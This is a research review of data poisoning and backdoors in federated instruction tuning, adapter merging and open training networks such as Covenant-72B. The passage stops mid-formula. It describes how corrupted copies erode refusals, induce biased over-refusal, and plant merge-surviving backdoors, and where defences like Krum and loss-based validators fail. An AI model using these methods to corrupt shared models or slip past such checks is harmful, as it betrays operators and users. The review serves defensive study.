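In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) say they are the first to show that corrupted copies can undermine safety in this kind of training. They used ten copies of Llama 2 7B. Seven trained on real conversations between people and chatbots, from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The three corrupted copies trained on harmful requests paired with answers that complied, taken either from BeaverTails, a public safety data set, or from another language model. Each copy had 500 examples, and the server picked three copies in each of 100 rounds. The corrupted copies followed the normal training procedure and did not enlarge their updates.

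The researchers then gave the shared model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard benchmark. They scored the replies in two ways. A rule-based score counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock refusal phrase. The MD-Judge score is the share of replies that MD-Judge, a language model built for this task, classifies as safe. The corrupted copies lowered the rule-based score by 33 to 48 points, depending on the data, and the MD-Judge score by 31 to 55 points. In the worst case, the MD-Judge score fell from 66.2% to 11.4%. Helpfulness on ordinary requests barely changed when the sound copies used LMSYS-Chat and fell slightly when they used WildChat.

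Ye and colleagues tested six existing defences, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. They report in their abstract that safety fell by up to 70% and that these defences regained at most 4%. The detailed results don't match either figure if both refer to percentage points. The largest loss was 54.8 points, and the largest gain from an existing defence was 15 points on the rule-based score and 5.4 on MD-Judge. The 15-point gain raised the score to only 45.6%, compared with 79.0% without corruption. In some tests, the median and trimmed mean left the model less safe than plain averaging did.

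The experiment started from a version of Llama 2 that Meta had not yet tuned as a chat assistant, so the corrupted copies mostly kept the shared model from learning to refuse, rather than making it forget. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started from Llama 2 7B Chat, which already had safety training, and corrupted up to four of ten copies. One test used the corrupted copies to try to plant a backdoor that would make the model comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The shared model complied with 48% of harmful requests that had the trigger and 44% of those that didn't, so the damage extended well beyond requests with the trigger.

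When Chen and colleagues removed suspicious updates with their own defence, both figures fell to 1%. This suggests that the corrupted updates, rather than instruction tuning itself, had caused most of the loss. By contrast, a backdoor that made the model express negative opinions worked 71% of the time with the trigger and never without it. It may be harder to change a model's refusal of some harmful requests without affecting its refusal of others.

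### Why robust rules miss the corruption

Ye and colleagues argue that updates from sound and corrupted copies look alike because the training goals are alike. Sound copies learn to answer ordinary requests directly and in detail, and corrupted copies learn to answer harmful requests the same way. To test this, they measured the similarity between updates from ten copies trained on five data sets, two of which were harmful. The corrupted copies' updates did not form a separate group, and Krum gave zero weight to two sound copies.

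The small number of copies per round may also have weakened the defences. Krum's original guarantee requires more than $2f+2$ copies to withstand $f$ corrupted ones, so it doesn't hold for three copies even if only one is corrupted. If three of ten copies are corrupted and the server picks three of the ten at random each round, most of those picked will be corrupted in about 18% of rounds, and no robust rule can withstand a corrupted majority. But Krum did little better in tests with 50 and 100 copies when 30% were corrupted. With 100 copies, it raised the rule-based score from 37.3% to 45.2%, compared with 79.2% without corruption.

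*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on two newer models, again with ten copies and three per round. The table shows how safety fell as more copies were corrupted. The sound data came from LMSYS-Chat and the harmful data from BeaverTails.

| Corrupted copies in ten | Llama 3.1 8B, rule-based score | Llama 3.1 8B, MD-Judge | Qwen2.5 7B, rule-based score | Qwen2.5 7B, MD-Judge |
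|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.77 | 75.77 | 97.69 | 96.15 |
| 2 | 60.77 | 20.77 | 77.69 | 66.92 |
| 3 | 51.73 | 14.81 | 60.77 | 44.23 |
| 4 | 43.27 | 7.31 | 55.00 | 39.81 |
| 5 | 45.77 | 7.69 | 39.04 | 24.42 |

Corrupting two in ten copies lowered Llama's MD-Judge score by 55 points, while corrupting five in ten lowered it by only 13 more. The damage was therefore far from proportional to the share of corrupted copies. With two in ten corrupted, nearly half of all rounds would include only sound copies, but training in those rounds did not undo the harm, probably because ordinary conversations contain too few refusals. Qwen lost safety more gradually, so Llama's rate of loss can't be assumed to hold for other models.

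### A probe trained on examples of corruption

Tao and colleagues found that a simple classifier, which they call a probe, could tell the updates apart. The probe uses the changes to the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer. It joins them into one long list of numbers and divides by the list's length as a vector, so that only the direction of the change matters. From the resulting list, $\tilde{x}$, it computes

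$$s = \sigma(a \cdot \tilde{x} + c)$$

Here $a$ is a list of learned weights, $c$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability that the update is corrupted. The server gives suspicious copies less weight in the average and skips the round if too few of the copies it picked appear trustworthy.

This can work even when the distances between updates are nearly the same. Suppose an update has 10,000 weights, and sound copies vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in each weight. Two sound updates will typically be 141.4 units apart. If corrupted updates vary in the same way but also share a shift of 10 units in one direction, a sound and a corrupted update will typically be 141.8 units apart. Krum would hardly detect the difference, but the shift is ten times the normal spread along that direction. The server needs to know only the direction, which it can learn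 from labelled examples.

The researchers compared the probe with existing defences on the data from the previous table, and again using WildChat as the sound data. Three of the ten copies were corrupted in every row except the first. The scores are rule-based.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, LMSYS-Chat | Llama 3.1 8B, WildChat | Qwen2.5 7B, LMSYS-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, no corruption | 90.77 | 84.81 | 97.69 |
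| Mean | 51.73 | 49.42 | 60.77 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.54 | 47.51 | 60.38 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.19 | 45.96 | 72.88 |
| DnC | 60.00 | 48.65 | 80.58 |
| Probe, every training step | 88.85 | 80.58 | 70.38 |
| Probe, final update | 84.42 | 82.12 | 69.04 |
| Probe, shadow adapter | 91.92 | 79.42 | 97.88 |

On Llama, all three versions of the probe restored most of the lost safety, while the trimmed mean had almost no effect. DnC, a filter based on the direction in which updates vary most, restored over half of the lost safety on Qwen, where both it and Multi-Krum beat two of the three versions of the probe. Robust rules can therefore help against this kind of corruption, but their value depends on the model.

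The probe's main weakness is its need for labelled examples. Tao and colleagues trained it on simulated rounds in which half the copies were corrupted and every update had a label. The examples came from the same data sets as the main tests, but excluded the conversations that the copies trained on. The researchers report no test on a kind of corruption absent from the probe's training. The results show that the probe can recognize familiar kinds of corruption in new examples, but not that it would notice a new kind, such as slow goal drift.

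The probe also became less precise during training, because the updates changed along with the shared model. In the two versions that check the real updates, the server therefore stops revising each copy's trust rating after 20 of the 100 rounds. A copy that begins to drift in round 30 would keep its earlier good rating.

The shadow version avoids this problem by having each copy train a second adapter, used only for detection, from a fixed starting point. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of sound updates, compared with 5% to 18% for the version that checks every step. But the copies train their own shadow adapters, so the server has to trust a corrupted copy to train both adapters on the same data. That is reasonable for a faulty or drifting copy, but not for a Byzantine one. All versions also assume that the copies start from the same random adapter weights as the probe's training examples.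 An operator may also have to retrain the probe for each new base model.

### Repairing the model after averaging

An operator can also leave the corrupted updates in the average and repair the result. Ye and colleagues had the server train the final shared adapter for 500 more steps on 1,000 examples that paired ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. They compared three sources for these examples. The table shows the results with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails.

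| Repair | Rule-based score | MD-Judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption, no repair | 82.88 | 66.15 | 4.19 |
| Three of ten corrupted, no repair | 49.81 | 25.96 | 4.14 |
| Examples from an existing data set | 68.65 | 44.23 | 4.11 |
| Examples from another language model | 77.31 | 84.23 | 4.23 |
| Examples from the shared model itself | 62.69 | 72.88 | 3.73 |

Examples from another model worked best overall. The shared model, though itself in need of repair, could also produce useful examples of refusal because the researchers added a reminder to each harmful request that it was dangerous. Repair with these examples made the model somewhat less helpful. When the researchers used another model's examples for repair after each of seven aggregation rules, the MD-Judge score ended between 82% and 88% every time, so the choice of rule made little difference after repair.

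The model scored higher on MD-Judge after the best repair than it had without any corruption, because the extra training gave it safety training that the uncorrupted conversations had not. Repair also raised safety when no copy was corrupted, so it is useful even to an operator who does not suspect corruption.

The repair works because the operator knows in advance how the model should respond to harmful requests. The operator doesn't need to find the corrupted copy, so the repair could also help against an accidental fault or drift that weakens refusals. But Ye and colleagues repaired the model only once, before release. A fleet that keeps learning has no final round, so the server would have to repeat the repair after every average to keep the copies from running an unrepaired model. The repair took 500 steps, 50 times as many as each selected copy took in a round. Shorter repairs may be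 enough, since 100 steps already improved safety in all four combinations of data when the shared model wrote its own examples.

### Teaching a shared model to refuse chosen topics

Safety tuning is less likely to help if the corruption makes a model refuse too much. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) used corrupted copies to train a shared model to refuse harmless requests about a chosen subject. They tested this with questions about men or the US Democratic Party, and with questions that a gamer or a lawyer might ask. Ten copies of Llama 2 7B took part in all 30 rounds, each with 500 examples. The sound copies' examples included a small share of safety training.

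When one of the ten copies was corrupted, the shared model refused 58.75% of requests on the chosen topics, averaged over the four. It refused fewer than 10% of requests on other harmless topics. If the corrupted copy also changed its training procedure to put more weight on the refusals, the rate rose to 66.25%. Al Mamun and colleagues then corrupted two copies and tested four defences on refusals about the Democratic Party:

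| Aggregation or filter | Refusals, altered data only | Refusals, altered data and training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 95% | 98% |
| Multi-Krum | 92% | 96% |
| FreqFed | 94% | 97% |
| Mesas | 93% | 96% |
| AlignIns | 91% | 94% |

All ten copies reported in every round, which met Krum's requirement of more than $2f+2=6$ copies. Multi-Krum still made almost no difference. This is stronger evidence against relying on distance between updates than the experiments with three copies per round, where the small group could have caused the failure.

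The researchers' explanation is that the model already knows how to refuse. To make it refuse a new topic, training only has to make a familiar opening, such as an apology, more likely. Making it give new answers requires changing a whole sequence of words. They express this using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the model refuses a request with probability $p$, the smallest change that raises this probability to $\alpha$ is

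$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

Raising the probability from 5% to 90% requires a divergence of about 2.4. Raising it to 90% from 0.01%, which might be the probability of an answer the model would hardly ever give, requires about 8.0. The argument assumes that refusal is the more likely response at the start, and it applies to the model's outputs, not to how far its weights must move. But Al Mamun and colleagues also measured the updates and found that those that taught refusal were closer to the previous round's shared model than the sound updates were. A defence that discards distant updates would therefore be more likely to discard a sound one.

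Updates that taught compliance with harmful requests were farther away in the same comparison. The researchers also say that existing defences caught conventional trigger-based attacks in this setting, including attacks on safety training. This doesn't fit easily with the failures Ye and colleagues reported, but their attack used no triggers, and the number of copies per round also differed. It is unclear how much of the earlier failure came from similar training goals and how much from having few copies per round.

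Induced refusal can do serious harm. In a separate test without federated training, the researchers built a medical chatbot on a model tuned on data that was 1% corrupted. It refused 23% of medical questions when the patient's profile gave a South Asian ethnicity, but few of the same questions from other patients. An ordinary safety test would probably miss this because it uses harmful questions and scores refusals as successes. In the federated tests, MD-Judge still rated at least 90% of the undefended model's replies safe when two of ten copies were corrupted.

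Repair is also harder when the server doesn't know which topic to correct. Further tuning on unrelated material weakens the refusals but doesn't remove them. Al Mamun and colleagues tuned a corrupted model, which had been trained outside a federated system, on 1,000 examples about cricket. After 150 passes, it still refused 26% of requests about the Democratic Party and 27% of those about men. They warn that a server tuning the shared model on its own data might also erase some of what the copies had learned.

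### The evidence on a single corrupted copy

The experiments on lost refusals corrupted at least two of the ten copies, and usually three, so they don't show what one copy can do. Even the tests with 100 copies corrupted 30 of them. The clearest result for one copy comes from the induced-refusal study, which shows that averaging with nine sound copies does not always neutralize a corrupted one.

A backdoor may be harder for one copy to spread. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026), the backdoor succeeded less than 1% of the time when 10% of the copies held poisoned data, and more than 60% of the time when 40% did. Only a tenth of each affected copy's data was poisoned, whereas all 500 of the corrupted copy's examples in the induced-refusal study were used for the attack. That copy also trained on them ten times in every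 round, which gave it more time to move away from the others before averaging.

A lone corrupted copy may also be harder to detect. The defence that Chen and colleagues propose looks for unusually similar updates, because copies with the same backdoor goal tend to send them. It might therefore miss a corrupted copy when there is no second one sending similar updates. The defence links any two copies whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8, meaning they point in nearly the same direction, and then discards copies whose pattern of links differs from the majority's. In tests with up to four of ten copies corrupted, its detection accuracy averaged 95.5%.

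## Merging a misaligned adapter with a sound one

In jointly tuned chat models, the corrupted copies could alter the shared model again in every round. In a merge, a developer combines separately trained models or adapters once, by arithmetic on their weights, and uses the result. Merging can add a skill such as mathematics to a chat model with little compute, and public model hubs hold tens of thousands of merged models. Because no further training follows, researchers can use merges to measure how much of a bad adapter's behaviour remains after a single average.

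### Emergent misalignment

A language model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples can start to behave badly on subjects the examples don't cover. Betley and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. For example, a model tuned only on bad medical advice may also give misaligned answers when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. A copy that learned from one bad source could therefore acquire a much wider fault than the one in its data.

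Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested how merging affects this broader misalignment. They used four publicly released adapters, two each for the chat-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, one adapter had been trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. All four were broadly misaligned.

Each adapter has a narrow bad behaviour, giving bad advice on the subject it trained on, and a broad one, giving misaligned answers to general questions. The researchers could measure the two separately. For the medical adapters, they asked eight general questions, on topics such as boredom, gender roles and a difficult spouse, and eight more that put the same situations in a medical setting. No financial version of the second set existed, so they wrote one, and they advise readers who trust it less to treat the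 medical results as the main evidence.

A second language model rated each answer for alignment and coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that scored below a cutoff for alignment, so a merge that produced only gibberish would not count as misaligned. Without an adapter, both base models had a rate of zero.

### Mixing two adapters

The researchers combined the weight changes of two adapters, $\Delta W_{\text{bad}}$ and $\Delta W_{\text{partner}}$, according to

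$$\Delta W(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_{\text{bad}} + \lambda\,\Delta W_{\text{partner}}$$

The mixing weight $\lambda$ is the partner's share of the merged adapter. At 0 the merged adapter is the misaligned adapter alone, at 0.5 an equal mix, and at 1 the partner alone.

An adapter's share of the merge is a poor measure of its influence if one adapter's changes are much larger than the other's. Suppose the partner's change to some weight matrix is four times as long as the misaligned adapter's. At a share of 20%, the partner would contribute $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$ and the misaligned adapter $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$, so the two would contribute equally. To prevent this, the researchers first rescaled the partner so that its changes had the same length as the misaligned adapter's in every part of the network, a step they call norm matching.

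The table shows how much broad misalignment remained after merging. When the medical adapter was merged with a benign adapter, trained on an unrelated harmless task, the figure is a percentage of the medical adapter's original misalignment rate. When it was merged with the misaligned financial adapter, the figure is a percentage of the two adapters' average rate, weighted by their shares. The second column shows how much would remain with a benign partner if misalignment fell in proportion to the medical adapter's share.

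| Partner's share | Proportional fall | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, benign partner | Qwen, misaligned partner | Llama, misaligned partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 78% | 77% | 89% | 92% |
| 20% | 80% | 62% | 45% | 91% | 86% |
| 30% | 70% | 37% | 19% | 83% | 88% |
| 40% | 60% | 10% | 5% | 96% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 1% | 1% | 95% | 92% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 91% |

In an equal mix, merging with a benign adapter removed nearly all the broad misalignment, while merging with another misaligned adapter left 95% of it on Qwen and 92% on Llama. The medical and financial adapters had learned different narrow behaviours, but both pushed the model towards the same broad misalignment, so averaging them did not cancel it. The ups and downs in the last two columns are probably noise. Each figure comes from about 480 answers, and if the true misalignment rate were 30%, an estimate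 from a sample of that size would typically be off by about two points, or 7% of the true rate.

With a benign partner, the fall was much steeper than the partner's share would suggest. A likely reason is that the chance of a bad answer does not change in a straight line with the weights. Suppose it depends on a score $z$ through the usual S-shaped curve,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and that $z$ is −6 in the sound base model and 0 with the whole misaligned adapter. The chance of a bad answer is then 0.25% without the adapter and 50% with it. If a benign partner with a 30% share takes away 30% of the rise, $z$ falls to −1.8 and the chance to 14%, which is only 28% of its original value. At an equal mix, $z$ is −3 and 9% of the original chance remains. These numbers are only an illustration, and the measured fall at an equal mix was steeper still, perhaps because the benign adapter also pushes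 the model towards ordinary answers.

If five copies averaged their adapters and one was misaligned in this way, each copy would receive that adapter's changes at one-fifth strength, which might have no measurable effect. Zhou and Rodolà found that the misaligned adapter was already harmless by this measure when its share of the merge fell to 40%. They merged only two adapters at a time, so applying their result to five is an extrapolation. The result also can't be applied to repeated rounds of averaging, where one corrupted copy in ten was enough to teach a shared model to refuse chosen topics.

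### Narrow harm that outlasts the warning sign

As the benign share rose, broad misalignment fell faster than the narrow behaviour that came with it. With a benign share of 40%, the Qwen medical adapter kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its bad medical advice. Across the four adapters and seven mixing weights, the share of narrow behaviour that remained was significantly larger than the share of broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly smaller in none. Most of the six unclear cases were at the ends of the range, where almost all or almost none of both behaviours remained.

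This is a problem for anyone who tests the merged model. Suppose the original adapter gave misaligned answers to 20% of general questions and 40% of medical ones. At the same retention rates, the merged model would give them to 2% of general questions and about 15% of medical ones. A tester who asked 50 general questions would expect one bad answer and might dismiss it, while roughly one patient in seven would get bad advice. Before the merge, the broad misalignment would have alerted the tester to a problem with the adapter, but averaging removes it before it removes the bad medical advice.

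The gap varied with the adapter. In a control test, the researchers diluted each adapter with random changes of the same length instead of a real partner. At a share of 25%, this left:

| Adapter | Broad misalignment kept | Narrow behaviour kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 38% | 67% |
| Llama, medical | 36% | 56% |
| Qwen, financial | 87% | 88% |
| Llama, financial | 60% | 68% |

The financial adapters resisted dilution more than the medical ones, and for Qwen the gap between the two behaviours was only one point at this share. Operators therefore can't use the medical curve as a general rule for how much of a sound adapter will neutralize a bad one.

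The researchers traced the gap to how the adapters store the two behaviours. When they deleted a random 25% of the Qwen medical adapter's individual weight changes, it retained 67% of its narrow behaviour but only 48% of its broad misalignment, which suggests that it stored the narrow behaviour more redundantly. Keeping only the largest quarter of the changes preserved 86% of the narrow behaviour and 74% of the broad misalignment, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither. A filter that discarded small weight changes as noise would therefore leave most of the harm in place.

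More elaborate merging methods removed the misalignment faster, but were no more selective in a useful way. TIES, a popular method, discards small changes and resolves conflicts where adapters change the same weight in opposite directions. With a benign share of 10%, it left 48% of Qwen's broad misalignment and 66% of the narrow behaviour, compared with 85% of each under the plain weighted sum. TIES thus widened the gap between broad and narrow misalignment, which makes a merged model look safer than it is. The comparison used smaller samples than the main test, which found 78% rather than 85% for the plain sum, so differences of a few points mean little.

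### How far the result extends

Developers don't normally rescale adapters to equal length before merging them, so Zhou and Rodolà repeated the test without norm matching. When they merged with a mathematics adapter, broad misalignment still faded before the narrow behaviour at all five mixing weights they tried. A share of only 10% for an adapter trained for retrieval removed both behaviours.

The retrieval adapter's changes were presumably much larger than the misaligned adapter's, so its 10% share gave it far more than 10% of the influence. This was lucky, because a misaligned adapter with larger changes would gain influence in the same way, just as an attacker in federated averaging can by multiplying an update. The researchers didn't test that case, but an operator who relies on a benign majority would need to compare the sizes of the changes as well as count the adapters.

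The experiments have other limits. They cover only adapters, so they don't show what happens when someone averages all the weights of two models. The misalignment tests used only two model families, and the test with a misaligned partner used only one pair of adapters on each. The scores depend on a judge model, but this seems a minor weakness. A second judge model from another developer mostly agreed with the first. A person who rated 62 answers agreed with the first judge on 90% of them, and no choice of cutoff reversed the order in which the two behaviours faded.

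A larger gap for synchronized copies is that no one trained the merged models further, so the study can't show whether diluted misalignment would fade further or return if the copies kept learning. It could plausibly return through the bad medical advice, because a copy that still gave some of it might learn from its own answers.

### When one bad model does spoil the merge

An earlier and better-known result seems to contradict this one. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that these methods "do not only transfer domain expertise but also propagate misalignment".

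Zhou and Rodolà looked for misaligned answers to ordinary questions, while Hammoud and colleagues gave their models a fixed set of prompts and had Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judge the responses. A model with no active tendency towards harm can still fail the second kind of test if it doesn't reliably refuse.

The difference matters because averaging dilutes whatever only one of the models has, which can be the safety training. In Zhou and Rodolà's experiments, both adapters were added to a chat model that was already safe, so weakening the bad adapter brought the model back towards safe behaviour. When a developer merges a safety-trained model with specialist models that lack that training, averaging dilutes the refusals instead. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, though no experiment has yet compared the two situations directly.

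In two studies, averaging changed models' safety in opposite directions. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that when instruction-tuned models were averaged with their own earlier, untuned versions, scores on a test for toxic text fell as the untuned share rose, then levelled off near those of the untuned model. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025), the earlier version was the safer one. Tuning a safe model for a new task had damaged its safety, and averaging it with the version from before that tuning repaired some of the damage and also improved performance on the new task.

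If the models being merged are all safe, the merged model usually is too, at least when harmful requests are made in plain words. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) started from six chat models, including two versions of Llama 2 and one of Gemma. They tuned each on five harmless tasks, such as mathematics and programming, and merged the resulting models in pairs. For all six starting models, the merged models complied with 0.0% of harmful requests. This does not conflict with Hammoud and colleagues' result, because the models in each merge had started from the same safety-trained model and had each passed a safety test.

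In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged each of three chat models with a harmless mathematics adapter and, separately, with an "uncensored" fine-tune made to remove refusals. They used four merging methods at five strengths, which gave 120 merged models, and tested each with 400 harmful requests.

Before merging, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 20% of the requests and Llama 3.1 8B with 17%. The mathematics adapter did not raise either figure at any strength. It lowered them to as little as 9% and 7%, but the researchers found that this came mostly from how they had scored requests for copyrighted text. The uncensored fine-tune raised compliance steadily with its strength, to 61% on Qwen and 54% on Llama. Those peaks show the fine-tune's undiluted effect, because at full strength the simplest merging method just reproduces the uncensored model. The choice of method made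 almost no difference.

In Mistral 7B, by contrast, the harmless and harmful adapters had similar effects. The model complied with 48% of the requests before any merge and with between 51% and 65% after merging with either one. Weak safety training may not survive a merge even with a sound adapter. An operator who averages copies of such a model could therefore make it less safe when none of the copies is corrupted.

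Plain requests are also an incomplete test. When Ma and colleagues used an automated search for wordings that get past refusals, the Qwen models merged with the mathematics adapter complied with 28% to 38% of 50 requests, compared with 10% to 24% when the requests were plain. The corresponding Llama models stayed at 12% or below. The weakness came from Qwen rather than from merging, since the same search raised Qwen's compliance from 24% to 48% before any merge. But every merge built on Qwen had the weakness too, and under the usual test with fixed requests, the Qwen and Llama merges would have appeared about equally safe.

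### Backdoors made to survive the average

The faults discussed so far were not designed to survive merging, and neither are ordinary backdoors. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested existing backdoors in image classifiers. They worked well in a single model but succeeded less than 20% of the time after that model was merged with sound ones, because merging scaled down the weight changes they depended on.

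The researchers then built a backdoor meant to work however much weight the merge gave the model containing it. One contributed model was enough to put the backdoor into the merged model, where it succeeded more than 90% of the time. The backdoor could also affect tasks that other contributors had supplied. For example, a backdoored model that recognized everyday objects could make the merged model misread traffic signs, even though someone else had contributed the traffic-sign model. None of the existing defences the researchers tried stopped the backdoor.

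In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same in language models. In their main test on Llama 3 8B, they merged three models tuned for different text-classification tasks. One had a backdoor that made it give a fixed output whenever a rare word appeared. The table shows how often the backdoor worked on the three tasks after merging with the plain weighted sum and with three other methods.

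| Backdoor | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% |
| Built to survive merging | 100% | 91.8% to 100% |

The developer would have had little reason to suspect the model. Before the merge, it scored 80.8% on its own task, the same as a version without a backdoor. The merged model scored 3.4 points lower than a clean merge on that task and within about a point of it on the other two.

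Adding more sound models didn't stop the backdoor, which still worked every time when Yuan and colleagues merged six models instead of two. The merging method may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues explain that the most common method, task arithmetic, usually adds each model's changes at a fixed strength of about 0.3, however many models are merged. A corrupted model then keeps its full influence as sound ones join, without the dilution that protects a large federated system.

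The backdoor still worked well when the backdoored model had a 20% share of the merge. Lower shares weakened the backdoor, but they also reduced the skill the developer wanted from that model to nearly the level of random guessing.

Defences applied after the merge had mixed results. Tuning the merged model on 300 clean examples had no effect on the backdoor, even when the researchers also deleted a fifth of the weights. Having another model rephrase each input, which sometimes removed the rare word, cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to about 40%. A third defence compared the model's outputs with those of a sound reference model and replaced suspicious words. This stopped the fixed output completely but lowered accuracy on one task from 84.8% to 56.8%. A backdoor that reversed the correct label instead of producing a fixed word still succeeded about 70% of the time.

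Attackers can also build models that refuse harmful requests on their own but become unsafe when merged. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports harmful response rates of up to 85.4% for such merges. Testing each model before merging would have caught the uncensored fine-tune but would miss these models, so the merged model needs to be tested too.

One proposed defence is to subtract a backdoor from the merged model's weights. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, define a backdoor as the difference between the weights of a model that has it and those of a clean model tuned on the same task. Adding this difference installs the backdoor, and subtracting it weakens the backdoor. A developer doesn't know the attacker's difference, but Pawlak and colleagues found that backdoors which survive merging tend to resemble one another, because they exploit weaknesses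 already present in the shared base model. They therefore train a simple backdoor of their own and subtract its difference from the merged model, and they report that this also weakens backdoors unknown to the developer. Their experiments used image models, and an attacker who knew of the defence might try to avoid the resemblance it depends on.

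## Open training networks that check each contribution

A developer who merges public adapters can test each one and discard any that fail. An open training network has to decide which updates to keep in every round, and those updates come from strangers. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe the largest such run they know of. They trained a language model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, and anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could take part. Bittensor, a blockchain network, paid participants in crypto tokens. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* reports that the developer, Covenant AI, left Bittensor in April 2026. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B.

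### One round of Covenant-72B

Each participant trains its copy for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes, and then compresses its update. It keeps the 64 largest values in each block of 4,096 and stores each as a 2-bit number with a 12-bit position. This shrinks a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The participant adds most of what it left out to its next update, so small changes build up until they are large enough to send.

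Participants upload their compressed updates to cloud storage. A program called a validator chooses up to 20 updates, and every participant downloads and averages those same updates, so all copies start the next round with the same weights. This is federated averaging in which each chosen update counts equally. Rounds included 16.9 updates on average, so each one made up about 6% of the result, compared with 1% or less in the phone systems.

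The system also rescales updates relative to their median length, which prevents one participant from taking over the model by scaling up its update. In the five-copy example, the median length is 1.1. If the system rescales every update to that length, the four sound ones become 1.1 each and the −20 becomes −1.1, so the mean is 0.66.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

The checking system, Gauntlet, dates from a smaller run. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, used it to train a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. Its main measure is the loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts the next token of a text. The validator measures the loss on a random sample of text $D$, applies one participant's update at reduced strength, and measures again. With the shared weights $w_t$ and the update $\Delta_k$,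 the score is

$$s_k = L(w_t, D) - L(w_t + \beta\Delta_k, D)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\beta$ sets the reduced strength. An update that lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.496 scores 0.004, while one that raises it to 2.600 scores −0.100.

These scores vary widely from round to round, even when a participant does nothing differently, so the validator uses them only to rank participants within a round. It then feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games.

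Because updates are visible to everyone on the network, a participant could upload someone else's update and collect a reward for no work. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own portion of the data in every round. An honest update should help more on that portion than on random text, and the validator keeps a running record of whether it does:

$$\mu_k \leftarrow \gamma\,\mu_k + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(s_k^{\text{assigned}} - s_k^{\text{random}}\right)$$

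$\gamma$ sets how much earlier results count. The record $\mu_k$ rises towards 1 for a participant that trains on its assigned data and stays near 0 for one that ignores it. Checks that take less compute detect late contributions, wrong formats and copies that are out of sync with the shared model. Each failed check multiplies $\mu_k$ by 0.75, so four failures in a row cut it to about a third. The final score is $\mu_k$ times the OpenSkill rating.

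In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, only updates from the 15 participants with the highest final scores entered the average. But the validator had time to measure the loss for only five participants per round, so at least ten of the 15 updates went into the shared model without a loss test in that round. Participants qualified mainly on their past record. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a participant could send one bad update before its rating fell, and that Gauntlet might never detect some malicious behaviour. Rescaling limits the damage from a single bad update, but it doesn't help with behaviour the score doesn't measure.

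### How many contributions the validator left out

At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the validator accepted 16.9 of those updates, leaving out about 31%. This percentage doesn't measure cheating, because the validator accepted at most 20 updates per round and so excluded some whatever their quality. However, an average of 3.1 of the 20 places stayed empty, which suggests that other updates failed the checks, although some rounds may have had fewer than 20 participants.

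Lidin and colleagues mention that Gauntlet filters out submissions suspected of copying, but they don't say how many there were or describe any attempt to plant a backdoor. According to Learn Bittensor, a guide to the network, the training system penalizes two forms of cheating: copying other participants' updates, and sending updates that improve the model only on the sender's own data. Both are ways to get paid for little useful work. The 2025 paper adds a third, which is registering several times and uploading the same update under each name.

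Payment can also distort training even when nobody intends harm. In the first half of the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the loss fell faster than in a conventional comparison run. Lidin and colleagues think participants may have processed extra data or tuned their settings to lower the loss immediately. They warn that participants trying in good faith to earn more could accidentally send faulty updates. Composer's flawed reward likewise distorted its training without an attacker.

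### What a loss test can detect

A loss test works well against an update that is useless or destructive. In simulations of Gauntlet's rating, a participant that trained on twice the usual amount of data soon received a higher rating than an ordinary one, and a participant whose copy was three rounds out of date soon received a lower one. Neither simulation included an update that improved the model's predictions while changing its behaviour in some other way.

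The formula suggests that such an update could score well. For a small $\beta$,

$$s_k \approx -\beta\, g \cdot \Delta_k$$

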